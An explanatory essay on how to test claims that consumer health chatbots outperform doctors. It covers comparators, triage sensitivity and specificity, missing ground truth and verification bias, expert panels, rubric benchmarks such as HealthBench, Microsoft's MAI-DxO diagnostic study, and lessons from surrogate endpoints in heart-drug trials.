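# How to test claims that a medical AI is better than doctors when the public is already using it

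## What does it mean to say that an AI is better than doctors?

Consumer medical AI is software that answers people's questions about their own health in conversation, without a doctor taking part. It is mostly a feature of general chatbots. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reported in June 2026 that more than 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health, in billions of messages. Five weeks later, OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) put the number at more than 300 million. The growth was probably less sudden than it looks, because Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* notes that the company had also given the 230 million figure in January. These totals include people asking about insurance and exercise plans as well as symptoms, so they aren't a count of people with medical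 problems.

The products can now also use a patient's own health data. In January OpenAI announced a separate health space inside ChatGPT (*Introducing ChatGPT Health*, 2026) and tried it with a limited group. In July it began opening the feature to all adult users in the United States, who can connect their hospital records and the data from their watches and phones. On 12 March Microsoft announced a service that can draw on records from more than 50,000 American hospitals and other providers (Gross, Hames and colleagues, *Introducing Copilot Health*, 2026). It began with a waiting list and later went into preview for American subscribers to Microsoft 365 (Microsoft AI, *Our values in operation*). Microsoft says that its consumer products answer over 50 million health questions a day. That figure includes the Bing search engine and counts questions, while OpenAI's counts people, so the two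 are not comparable. Anthropic and Amazon also have health products.

Microsoft set an unusually ambitious aim at its launch, "medical superintelligence". The phrase dates back at least to King and Nori's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (2025) and appears again in the title of Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). Gross and colleagues define it as health AI that would combine a general physician's breadth of knowledge with a specialist's depth. They end their post by stating that Copilot Health "is not a substitute for professional medical advice". The aim and the disclaimer are compatible, since the first describes a future goal and the second a product on sale now. But the definition covers only knowledge, so a system could meet it without improving any patient's health.

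### Five claims that sound like one

A superhuman claim is a claim that an AI outperforms qualified experts at a stated task under stated conditions. Publicity tends to leave out the task and conditions, which makes it unclear which of at least five claims is meant: that the AI knows more than doctors, that it writes better answers, that it diagnoses more accurately, that it leads people to better decisions, or that it leaves them healthier.

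Suppose a 58-year-old man wakes at two in the morning with pressure in his chest. He feels slightly sick, and he ate late. He types this into a chatbot on his phone. People often ask chatbots such questions at night. *Microsoft launches Copilot Health, a dedicated space for personal health data* (Nolan, 2026) describes Microsoft's analysis of more than 500,000 Copilot conversations from January 2026. Nearly one in five involved the user's own symptoms or condition, and these questions rose sharply in the evening and overnight. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that seven in ten ChatGPT health conversations happen outside normal clinic hours.

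A chatbot may well have more medical knowledge than any one doctor. It can list the causes of chest pain, from acid reflux to a heart attack to a clot in the lung, and give the current guideline for each. But it can still give a poor answer, for example by sending a patient with chest pain fifteen causes in alphabetical order, with the advice to call an ambulance near the bottom.

Suppose instead that the AI's text is short, calm and clear about what is uncertain, and that physicians who read it afterwards prefer it to a colleague's. They are judging answer quality, which is the merit of the text by itself. OpenAI reported a finding of this kind in June, when it said that physicians rated its model's answers above physician-written ones. Text that physicians prefer can still point to the wrong illness. The man mentioned his late dinner but left out that he was sweating, because he didn't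 think it mattered, and the chatbot settled on reflux.

Now suppose the chatbot gets the diagnosis right. It asks about sweating, lists a heart attack first and tells him to call an ambulance. He reads that reflux is also possible, remembers having something like this in the spring, and goes back to bed. The user decision is what a person does after the exchange, and it doesn't depend only on whether the diagnosis is accurate. Cost, embarrassment or not wanting to wake anyone can also affect it.

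A better decision may not improve his health. Suppose the chatbot's advice leads him to call at ten past two instead of four, but the nearest hospital can't open a blocked artery and the transfer takes until dawn. The damage to his heart is the same as if he had waited. The patient outcome, meaning what happens to his health, depends on ambulances, hospital staff and the course of the illness. It also depends on other people's decisions, because he will wait longer for a bed if the same advice sends many people with reflux to the emergency department that night.

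A wrong diagnosis can also lead to the right care. The chatbot could mistake his heart attack for a clot in the lung, and he would still go to hospital, where a doctor would record his heart's electrical activity and find the real cause. For someone at home, the useful judgement is often triage (deciding how urgently a person needs care, and where), and triage can be right when the diagnosis is wrong. Researchers therefore can't tell from a high or mediocre diagnostic score alone whether a chatbot benefits patients. They have to test the decision about care and the patient's outcome directly.

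### Better than whom?

The comparator is whatever a study measures the AI against. For the man with chest pain, it could be a cardiologist who has his test results, an average general practitioner on the telephone, a web search, or no advice until morning. The same AI answer might be worse than the cardiologist's, as good as the general practitioner's, and much better than a web search or no advice.

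The choice of comparison can change a headline number considerably. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that Microsoft's diagnostic system named the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 difficult published cases, while physicians did so in 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without. The system was therefore either 2.3 or nearly 3.8 times as accurate as the doctors, depending on whether they could look things up. The comparison did not include specialist teams.

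For a consumer product, the fairest comparison is often with something weaker than a doctor. A cardiologist isn't available at two in the morning, and for some people neither is anyone else. OpenAI counts nearly 600,000 healthcare messages a week from users in underserved rural areas of the United States. Ashley Alexander, the company's vice president for health products, made a version of this argument in July, telling reporters that hundreds of millions of people already go to the internet for health information. The point is fair, and it supports the claim that a chatbot beats a web search, but not the claim that it beats a doctor. A company that advertises its chatbot as better than a doctor but defends it as better than a web search is defending a different claim, which needs different evidence. The comparison with doctors may also change, because OpenAI offers a version of ChatGPT for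 clinicians, and the doctors being compared may soon be using the same AI.

### Good on average, unsafe in an emergency

Most chest pain that people type into a phone is not a heart attack, which makes average accuracy misleading. If 1,000 people described chest pain to a chatbot and 30 had a real emergency, a chatbot that told everyone to rest and see a doctor in the morning would be right 970 times. Its accuracy would be 97%, but it would miss all 30 emergencies. A cautious doctor might send all 30 to hospital, along with 200 others who didn't need to go, and would have an accuracy of only 80%.

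Testers therefore report both sensitivity, the share of real emergencies that the AI sends to emergency care, and specificity, the share of other cases that it doesn't send there. Alexander told Fierce Healthcare and other reporters that OpenAI's latest models recommend immediate emergency care more than 99% of the time when they should (sensitivity) and avoid needless escalation 99% of the time (specificity).

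These are strong results, but they come from the company's own evaluations, and they depend on how many of the chosen cases were textbook heart attacks and how many were heart attacks that the patient mistook for indigestion. Even low error rates would also affect many people at this scale. If one in every thousand of the 300 million weekly users had an emergency (an invented rate, since no one has published the true one), that would be 300,000 people. A 1% miss rate would fail 3,000 of them each week, and a 1% false alarm rate among everyone else would send about three million people to hospital unnecessarily. Judging whether that is worse again requires a comparison, in this case with what the same people would have done without the AI.

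More medical knowledge doesn't reliably make a model safer in rare cases. The supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, describes a test called NOHARM. Its makers took 100 real cases in which primary care doctors had consulted specialists, and had specialists rate thousands of possible actions for benefit and harm. Then they ran 31 language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, on the same cases. The models' recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases, and safety scores correlated only moderately with scores on existing tests of AI and medical knowledge.

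### No clinician between the advice and the act

When a hospital buys a diagnostic tool, the tool's suggestions go to a doctor, who can examine the patient, order a test and overrule the software. Someone using a medical AI at home has no doctor to catch its errors. They supply the facts without knowing which ones matter, then decide alone whether to act on the reply. Connected medical records help supply the facts, though OpenAI warns that they can be out of date and may still list a drug the user no longer takes. In Microsoft's analysis, one in seven personal health questions concerned someone else, such as a child, parent or partner, so the user was describing another person's symptoms.

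Both companies answer that their products aren't doctors. Dominic King, a former surgeon who runs health at Microsoft AI, told Fierce Healthcare in *Microsoft unveils Copilot Health as an AI health companion for consumers*, "We're not giving definitive diagnosis or definitive treatment plans." OpenAI says that ChatGPT is not for diagnosis or treatment. Such statements may matter in court, but they matter less to a user who only wants to know whether to call an ambulance.

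A lawsuit from July 2026 illustrates how harm could occur. A Florida man alleges that dangerous recommendations from ChatGPT delayed his care for a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung that can kill. He wants the court to halt ChatGPT Health until independent evaluators find it safe. Alexander replied that treating chatbots as the full explanation for people's medical decisions is an oversimplification. She is right that a decision has several causes, and one allegation can't establish how often this harm happens. Her point also applies to the good news OpenAI reports, since a user who recovers also had other reasons for going to hospital.

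### Three kinds of evidence

The quickest evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test cases with a scoring method. Researchers use them to compare AI systems with each other and sometimes with people. Multiple-choice questions are scored with an answer key. Free text is usually scored with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as "tells the user to call emergency services". OpenAI's HealthBench, one of the best known, has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 such criteria. Benchmarks cost little to repeat, can include as many rare emergencies as their makers want to write, and don't put patients at risk. They provide evidence on the first three claims, about knowledge, answers and diagnosis, but even there they can mislead. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* points out that a system with near-perfect marks on multiple-choice questions may do poorly when new and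 conflicting information arrives, as when the man adds ten minutes later that his arm hurts. The computer scientist Deborah Raji and colleagues go further, arguing that exam-style tests don't measure clinical ability at all, according to Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?* Most benchmarks also use descriptions of patients instead of real ones, so they can't show whether someone like the man in the bedroom would decide to go back to sleep.

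A clinical trial gives people the product and measures what happens. In a randomised controlled trial, researchers assign participants by chance to the intervention or to a comparator. The groups then differ only by chance at the start, so a later difference can count as the intervention's effect. Before the trial begins, researchers choose an endpoint, which is the result they will measure. For chest pain, they might choose death within thirty days, which is a patient outcome, or whether people sought care within the hour, which is a user decision and far easier to measure. A surrogate endpoint is an early or easy measurement that stands in for the outcome that matters, and it can improve when that outcome does not. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?"* cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics where an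 AI tool improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but had no effect on treatment failure. Trials are the only one of the three that compares what happened with a fair estimate of what would have happened otherwise. They are also slow compared with the pace of new models. OpenAI released one free model in March 2026 and a better one in May.

Post-market surveillance means collecting and analysing reports of harm or failure once a product is on sale. Drugs need it because a side effect that strikes one patient in 50,000 will probably not appear in a trial of 3,000. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users should be well suited to it. Companies also run production monitoring, automated checks on the conversations in their live products, which can flag a doubtful statement within moments. But these checks cover only the text of the conversation, and a report of harm needs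 someone who knows both what the chatbot wrote and what happened to the patient. In a hospital, that might be a nurse. If the man with chest pain takes an antacid, goes back to bed and dies before morning, the conversation is on his phone, and the doctor who signs the death certificate has no reason to look at it.

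## What counts as the right answer when outcomes come late?

Ground truth is the fact or outcome used to score a judgement. In chess, it is known when the game ends. If a program plays a move that every grandmaster considers a blunder and goes on to win, the grandmasters were probably wrong. Nobody has to play better than the program to see that it won. That is why a victory over a legendary player readily demonstrates superhuman skill, as *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) points out. Mathematicians can trust a proof that none of them could have found, because programs called proof checkers test each step of a formally written proof against the rules of logic. Weather forecasters wait a little longer, but they can check a forecast of rain for Thursday by Friday, and a year of daily forecasts gives them 365 outcomes to check.

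Medicine has some quick answers too. An X-ray usually shows within the hour whether a wrist is broken. But suppose a chatbot tells the 58-year-old man who woke with pressure in his chest that he probably has reflux, and he feels fine by morning. He may have had reflux, or he may have had a small heart attack that will weaken his heart over the next five years, and it's possible no one will ever find out which.

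### Why the truth comes late or never

Part of the problem is delay. A doctor who prescribes a drug to lower cholesterol hopes to prevent a heart attack ten years from now, and an AI that gives the same advice will be out of use long before then.

Chance adds to the problem of late outcomes. Suppose that, with a certain kind of chest pain, 2 in 100 people who stay at home die within a month, compared with 1 in 100 who go to hospital. Advice to stay at home doubles the risk of death, yet 98 of every 100 people who follow it will survive the month, and many will be grateful for it. Researchers would need to follow thousands of patients to distinguish this difference from chance.

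A patient can take only one course of treatment, so even a clear outcome doesn't show what would have happened under another. Cardiac arrest is an extreme case. Many patients remain in a coma after doctors restart their hearts, and someone has to decide whether to continue life support. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, studied 2,497 such patients. Nobody can know whether 1,429 of them would have recovered with continued treatment, because doctors withdrew or limited it or because something else, such as organ failure, intervened. Developers have often recorded such patients as not having recovered. A model trained on those records mostly learns when doctors stop treatment. It can look accurate because it predicts their decisions, and if doctors then rely on its pessimistic predictions,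 those predictions can bring about the deaths they forecast.

Shen and colleagues used expert estimates instead. Three to five specialists judged each patient's chance of recovery had treatment continued. These estimates are still guesses, but they showed that models that ranked the patients with known outcomes about equally well gave quite different probabilities for the patients whose outcomes were unknown. A developer who looked only at that ranking could not have told the models apart.

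In other cases the correct diagnosis could be established, but nobody checks. Doctors order tests for the patients who worry them, so patients with a confirmed diagnosis are not typical. Statisticians call the resulting error verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives an invented example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer. The scan looks abnormal in 100 of them, and 75 of those agree to a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy anyway, and 5 have cancer. Among people who had a biopsy, the scan found 50 of 55 cancers (91% sensitivity) and correctly cleared 35 of 60 people without cancer (58% specificity).

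Both figures leave out the 360 people with normal scans who never had a biopsy. If cancer was as common among them as among the 40 who did, the scan missed about 50 cancers in all, so its sensitivity was about 57% and its specificity about 91%, nearly the reverse of the first result. This correction is uncertain because it depends on only five missed cancers found by biopsy. If the biopsies had found three instead, the corrected sensitivity would have been 69%.

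Researchers can sometimes follow up patients who did not have the definitive test. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of a scan for lung clots in which 131 patients had a normal or nearly normal scan, but only 57 of them had the definitive test. For the other 74, the researchers relied on whether signs of a clot appeared later. That is better than leaving those patients out, but if the scan missed a small clot that then dissolved by itself, the scan would be counted as correct.

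Verification bias can impair an AI's predictions as well as inflate its score. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models to read electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. The models learned from emergency patients who had undergone catheterisation, an invasive test of the heart's arteries, and predicted which of them would then have an artery reopened or bypassed. They were measured by AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a random patient with the outcome than to a random patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Among tested patients, the models reached 0.740 to 0.770. Among patients whom doctors had not tested, they reached only 0.381 to 0.478 at predicting serious cardiac events over the next 30 days, which is worse than guessing.

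The likely reason is that doctors know things that an ECG does not show. They seldom catheterise someone with a normal ECG unless something else worries them, such as the symptoms or a blood test. A normal ECG can therefore be associated with disease among tested patients, and a model trained on them can learn to treat it as a warning sign. The two sets of scores concern different outcomes, which might explain part of the fall. But Schubert and colleagues also trained models on patients from a Chinese hospital and tried them on the same group of untested patients. Models trained to detect heart attacks with clear ECG signs scored 0.680 to 0.709, while one trained to detect unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal, scored 0.310. This matters for consumer products because many people who describe chest pain to a chatbot have not been tested by a doctor.

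### A panel in place of the truth

Researchers who can't obtain the ground truth use a reference standard. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) defines this as the best available method for establishing whether a patient has the condition. It may be a biopsy, a blood test or a period of follow-up. Most conditions have no single error-free test (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*, 2013), so researchers often ask a panel of experts to settle each diagnosis. This is more rigorous than taking the diagnosis codes already in patients' charts, as some evaluations do (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, 2026).

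A panel can weigh several tests together, and pooling opinions cancels some individual mistakes. But experts disagree a good deal. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by physicians on whether chatbot answers met particular criteria. The physicians split in 22.5% of cases, and in 25.8% of those about emergency referrals. Missing or ambiguous information more than doubled the odds of a split but explained only about 3% of the variation, so better-written cases would help only slightly. Experts also disagree outside chatbot evaluations. The paper cites a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists' agreement was 75.3% overall and 48% for borderline abnormalities.

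Most studies then reduce the panel's view to a yes or a no, so a case the panel thought just likely enough for a yes counts the same as a certain one. Jenniskens, Naaktgeboren and colleagues (2018), in *Dichotomization of the reference standard*, used a simulation to show how this biases estimates of accuracy. Uncertain verdicts can also make an AI look more expert than it is. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) draws on 500 chest X-rays, each labelled by five radiologists, and argues that neither people nor models can usually score well where the labels are uncertain. On such cases, an AI may seem to match the experts only because everyone scores badly.

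### How the better judge scores lower

A panel that is usually right can still rank an AI and a doctor in the wrong order. Suppose the panel decides whether each of 100 patients needs emergency care and is right in 90 cases. The AI is right in 95 and is equally likely to err on the cases the panel got right and the cases it got wrong. The doctor, who learned medicine much as the panel did, is right in 88 and makes 8 of the panel's 10 errors.

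| Cases out of 100 (the AI's are averages) | AI | Doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and panel both right | 85.5 | 86 |
| Only the judge right | 9.5 | 2 |
| Only the panel right | 4.5 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 0.5 | 8 |
| **Truly right** | **95** | **88** |
| **Agrees with the panel** | **86** | **94** |

On a yes-or-no question, the doctor and the panel give the same answer when both are wrong, so the doctor gets credit for the 8 errors they share. The AI loses credit for its 14 disagreements with the panel, although it is right in 9.5 of them. Even a perfect AI would score only 90, four points below the doctor. A doctor or an AI can score above 90 only by repeating some of the panel's mistakes, so scores against the panel can't show that an AI is better than the panel.

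The reversal comes more from the shared errors than from the panel's fallibility. If the doctor's errors had also been independent of the panel's, the doctor would have scored about 80, and the AI would have come first. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* similarly found in simulations that an imperfect reference standard strongly biased the difference between two tests only when one test's errors were strongly correlated with the standard's and the other's were not. Doctors who share textbooks and training with a panel may well share its errors. An AI that learned from the same textbooks may share them too, which would make its score too high.

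The FDA guidance warns that two tests can agree and both be wrong, and that a disagreement doesn't prove the new test wrong. One remedy it describes is to apply a better test, if one exists, to every disagreement and to a random sample of the agreements. The sample is essential. If researchers rechecked only the disagreements in the example, the AI's score would rise to 95.5 and the doctor's to 96, because they would miss the 8 errors that the doctor and the panel had in common.

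Xu and colleagues found a limited way to use fallible human labels to show that a classifier is more accurate than humans. If two experts are each right with probability *a*, independently of each other, both are right in *a*² of cases, so they agree at least that often. For a large panel, the average member's accuracy therefore can't exceed the square root of the average agreement between pairs. If pairs agree 70% of the time, the average member is right at most 84% of the time. The AI's agreement with the panel's pooled verdict sets a minimum for the AI's accuracy. An AI that agreed with that verdict in 86% of cases would be more accurate than the average member, allowing for sampling error.

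The proof assumes that experts are no less likely to be right when a colleague is right, which is plausible. It also assumes that, on the cases the panel gets wrong, the AI is right more often than it repeats the panel's error. The AI in the example easily meets this second assumption. The doctor, who is right in only 2 of those 10 cases, does not, so agreement of 94 overstates the doctor's accuracy. Without the ground truth, nobody can check which of the two a real AI resembles. The method also shows only that the AI beats the average panel member, not that it beats the whole panel or its best specialist.

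### Grading by opinion and guideline

*Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (Kaul and Khurshid, 2026) argues that both the training and the testing of medical AI neglect what happens to patients after treatment. Doctors spend years in residency seeing those outcomes. Language models learn medicine mostly from web pages, journal articles, guidelines and exam questions, and some also learn from patients' notes and scans. But of the general medical models reviewed in the paper, only small ones built solely on electronic health records had learned from data linking real patients' treatments to their outcomes.

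Kaul and Khurshid examined 789 published evaluations of language models that were nominally about treatment. In 702 of them (89%), the right answer came from guidelines or human opinion. Only 16 were reusable tests about treatment that used real outcomes, and none of those took the outcomes from a randomised trial.

Kaul and Khurshid give the example of an 87-year-old woman with heart failure and swollen feet. Her heart drug diltiazem was causing the swelling, and the furosemide she took for the swelling was worsening her low potassium. Her physician stopped the diltiazem, reduced the furosemide and treated her successfully. When Kaul and Khurshid put the case to OpenEvidence, an AI service for clinicians, it followed the heart-failure guidelines and recommended raising the dose of furosemide. The case illustrates how an answer can follow the guidelines and still miss the cause of the problem,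 though a single case chosen to make a point can't establish how often this happens.

An answer key can fail in the same way. In another published case, a 28-year-old woman's pancreatitis cleared up on ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug. Kaul and Khurshid turned the case into a multiple-choice question and, as some benchmark makers do, had an AI check the answer against the drug's official label. The AI marked "ineffective" as correct. When they attached the case report, it chose the right answer.

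They also question whether agreement between graders shows that the graders are right. HealthBench uses GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, to grade answers because it agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with each other. In 5,105 judgements about whether an answer was factually accurate, GPT-4.1 and the two clinicians who looked at the answer all agreed 66.2% of the time. There is no outside fact to show who was right in the rest. The data would fit equally well if GPT-4.1 was right in 66.2% of cases and the clinicians in 87.6%, or if GPT-4.1 was always right and the clinicians were right in 78.5%.

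Kaul and Khurshid then asked whether clinicians who write grading criteria add anything to the guidelines. They analysed HealthBench Professional, a test with 525 conversations begun by medical professionals and 1,135 clinician-written criteria. After they set aside 150 criteria on matters such as formatting, 985 remained. An AI found a supporting passage in a guideline or similar document for 881 of these, and the researchers checked its work. Of the rest, 28 contradicted guidelines, 67 were not covered by them, and 9 concerned questions on which the guidelines note a lack of evidence or consensus. The share with support was therefore 89%, or 86% after an allowance for errors. In large studies of ordinary practice, care follows guidelines only about 55% to 60% of the time. Kaul and Khurshid suspect that experts given an abstract grading task rely on the documents and leave out what they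 have learned from patients.

That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't prove it. The first figure is a share of written criteria, while the second measures care, and the researchers accept that some departures from guidelines are just mistakes. Basing a criterion on a guideline doesn't make it worse either, since many guidelines rest on randomised trials. But the analysis does weaken the idea that physicians' criteria are a source of truth separate from the guidelines. An AI would score well on those criteria if it had memorised the guidelines, and might lose marks if it had found a better treatment.

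### Can patient records supply the answers?

Kaul and Khurshid propose to train medical AI more on long-term patient records and to test whether it can predict the results of completed randomised trials. They discuss six objections. On privacy, they reply that developers already train on sensitive patient data, and that treatment effects concern groups more than individuals. They concede that records are messier and far scarcer than text, so they expect the shift to take years. Some critics would say that any usable product must conform to guidelines and clinicians' consensus, but Kaul and Khurshid want AI to help improve the guidelines instead. They also doubt that attention to outcomes would devalue useful work on diagnosis or note-taking.

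Trials can be too small, lose participants or exclude typical patients. Kaul and Khurshid reply that these are known features of a trial's design, so a model can learn to allow for them. This answer is less convincing, because a model can allow for bias only as far as it is apparent from the published design.

Confounding, which is not among the six, is a more serious objection to using records. Doctors treat sicker people differently, so what the records show happened after a treatment may differ from what the treatment caused. Suppose 100 severely ill patients take a drug and 20 die, but 30 would have died without it. Another 100 patients with mild illness go without the drug, and 5 die. The drug saved ten lives, but in the records the people who took it died four times as often. Statisticians can adjust for how ill each patient was if the record contains it, but doctors often don't write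 down what worried them about a patient.

Kaul and Khurshid's proposal partly addresses this problem by testing the model against randomised trials. Randomisation prevents this kind of confounding, so a model that had learned confounded patterns from patient records would tend to predict a trial's result wrongly. But where no trial exists, they would test the model against effects estimated from other patient records, and the same confounding could affect both the model and those estimates.

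Outcomes can nevertheless reveal mistakes that doctors' opinions would miss. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer used an algorithm to estimate patients' risk of a heart attack and compared its estimates with doctors' decisions about whom to test. Some patients whom the algorithm rated as high-risk were not tested and later suffered harm, including death. If the algorithm had been graded against the doctors' decisions, its ratings of those patients would have counted as errors.

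### Fewer irregular heartbeats, more deaths

Deaths take time to count, so researchers often measure a surrogate endpoint instead. The best-known warning about surrogate endpoints comes from heart medicine. After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats, and those who do are more likely to die suddenly. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* gives the usual explanation, that extra beats can turn into fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart stops pumping. Several drugs suppressed the extra beats, so it seemed reasonable to expect them to save lives.

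The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested that expectation. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), the investigators first tried the drugs on 2,309 recruits. For 1,727 of them (75%), they found a drug that suppressed the extra beats. Only those patients went on to the randomised comparison with a placebo, so a drug had already achieved the surrogate endpoint in everyone compared. After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide, two of the drugs tested, had died (7.7%), against 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0%). The investigators stopped that part of the trial. Journal Watch reports a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the two drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

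The final analysis also found that non-fatal problems, such as fainting and chest pain, were about equally common in both groups, so a doctor who watched only for those would have had no warning of the deaths. The investigators also did not know why the drugs killed people.

*Outcome based subgroup analysis* re-examines a smaller trial of a related drug, lorcainide, which had a similar pattern. At six weeks, 2 of the 24 patients still available for measurement on the drug had severe rhythm disturbances, against 13 of 34 on placebo. But 9 of the 48 patients who began on lorcainide had died, compared with 1 of 47 on placebo, and patients who died could not be included in the rhythm measurements. The investigators concluded that lorcainide was effective against arrhythmia, which was true of the surrogate measure, rhythm disturbances in the patients who were still being measured.

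The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial enrolled people who had had a heart attack within the past two years, and *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors went too far when they extended its results to many other heart conditions. Other surrogates can still be useful. Blood pressure is one, because many trials have found that drugs that lower it also prevent strokes.

Nobody has yet done the same for rubric scores, which are a surrogate for patients' health. Diagnostic accuracy can mislead too. Kaul and Khurshid give the example of AI that looks for polyps, small growths in the bowel, during a colonoscopy. Some polyps grow so slowly that they would never harm the patient. An AI that found every polyp would have perfect sensitivity, but some patients would be treated unnecessarily.

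## What do benchmark wins over doctors show?

Most published wins over doctors are in diagnosis and answer quality. The most dramatic came in June 2025, when King and Nori announced that Microsoft's Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) had correctly diagnosed up to 85% of a set of difficult cases, more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians.

### Microsoft's 304 cases

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) used 304 consecutive cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which published them between 2017 and 2025 to teach its readers about difficult diagnoses. Earlier tests usually gave an AI the whole case at once. In this one, the test-taker began with two or three sentences and had to ask for everything else. One case opened with a 29-year-old woman whose sore throat, with swelling and bleeding around a tonsil, had not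 improved on antibiotics.

A separate AI, the Gatekeeper, held the full case file. At each turn, the player could ask questions, order specific tests or give a final diagnosis. The Gatekeeper revealed only the requested findings and refused vague requests. If the original article didn't include a test, the Gatekeeper made up a plausible result, because in early pilots the reply "Not Available" had hinted that the player was on the wrong track. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies and flagged eight as possible problems, but none gave away the diagnosis.

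MAI-DxO is one language model playing five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely illnesses and updates it after each finding. The second picks up to three tests that would best tell those illnesses apart. The third argues against the leading diagnosis, the fourth objects to expensive tests that would add little, and the fifth checks that the test orders are valid and the reasoning is consistent. After they debate, the panel asks a question, orders tests or gives a diagnosis.

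In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, suspected an antibiotic was the cause, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests, then confirmed the diagnosis with a test for toxic alcohols, at a cost of $795.

The highest score, 85.5%, came from running several panels in parallel and having another choose among their answers. But o3 alone scored 78.6%, so most of the lead over doctors came from the underlying general model. The panel helped more by cutting costs than by raising accuracy. In one setting it scored 79.9% at about $2,400 a case, compared with $7,850 for o3 alone and $2,963 for the doctors.

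The doctors were 21 generalists from the United States and Britain, 17 of them in primary care, with a median of 12 years' experience. They questioned the same Gatekeeper by text. They had no time limit, but they could not use search engines, language models or other online medical sources. They spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case and got 19.9% right, and the best doctor got 41%.

Nori and colleagues imposed the ban because a search might have turned up the original article. But a general practitioner who suspects an unusual cancer would normally look things up, ask a colleague and refer the patient to a specialist. Nori and colleagues acknowledge this and ask whether the AI should be compared with one doctor or a whole hospital team.

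In October, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) reported that the company's new orchestrator was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases, a smaller ratio than Microsoft had claimed earlier. The ratio also depends on how well the doctors did, so a smaller one doesn't mean that the AI got worse.

### How a rubric scores an answer

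A diagnosis can be compared with the one in the journal, but most questions people ask a chatbot have no single right answer. OpenAI built HealthBench in 2025 to score replies to such questions. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a similar test in Chinese, 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. GPT-4.1 then checks whether a reply meets each one.

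Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a guide to running the test with a public library of AI evaluations, works through an example in which a 45-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes writes that her doctor wants to start her on insulin, but she is afraid of needles and worried about low blood sugar. The first column of results below comes from the guide. The second is for an invented variant that adds one false medical detail to the same reply, and the third is for an invented short reply that explains why she needs insulin and how fine modern needles are.

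| Criterion | Points | Full reply | Full reply with a false detail | Short reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains why she needs insulin | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Gives safety monitoring instructions | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Addresses her fear of needles | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Tells her to consult her doctor about doses | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Makes up clinical information | −8 | 0 | −8 | 0 |
| Is too technical | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
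| **Total** | | **22** | **14** | **11** |
| **Score (total divided by 22)** | | **1.00** | **0.64** | **0.50** |

The short reply should lose marks because it didn't answer her question about low blood sugar. But the reply with the false detail still scores higher. If that detail were a wrong dose that could put her in hospital, the reply would lose the same eight points as for a harmless mistake. The benchmark's overall score is the average over all its conversations.

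The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that o3 scored 0.60 on HealthBench. Physicians without AI scored 0.13, according to Inspect Evals. The physicians were writing long chat replies, which OpenAI acknowledged isn't how doctors usually work, so their score doesn't mean that doctors' advice is right 13% of the time.

OpenAI also asked physicians to improve AI-written replies. Physicians scored 0.31 when they started with replies from its September 2024 models and 0.48 with replies from its April 2025 models. The April 2025 models alone scored 0.49. Physicians who started with the newer replies scored far higher than those who wrote their own, but they no longer improved the AI's text.

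### Unlimited time and the web

HealthBench Professional, from April 2026, tests replies to clinicians' questions about consultations, documents and medical research. The physicians who wrote replies had better conditions, with unlimited time and access to the web, and they scored 43.7 out of 100. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports a score of 59.0 for GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians, which has a built-in search of the medical literature.

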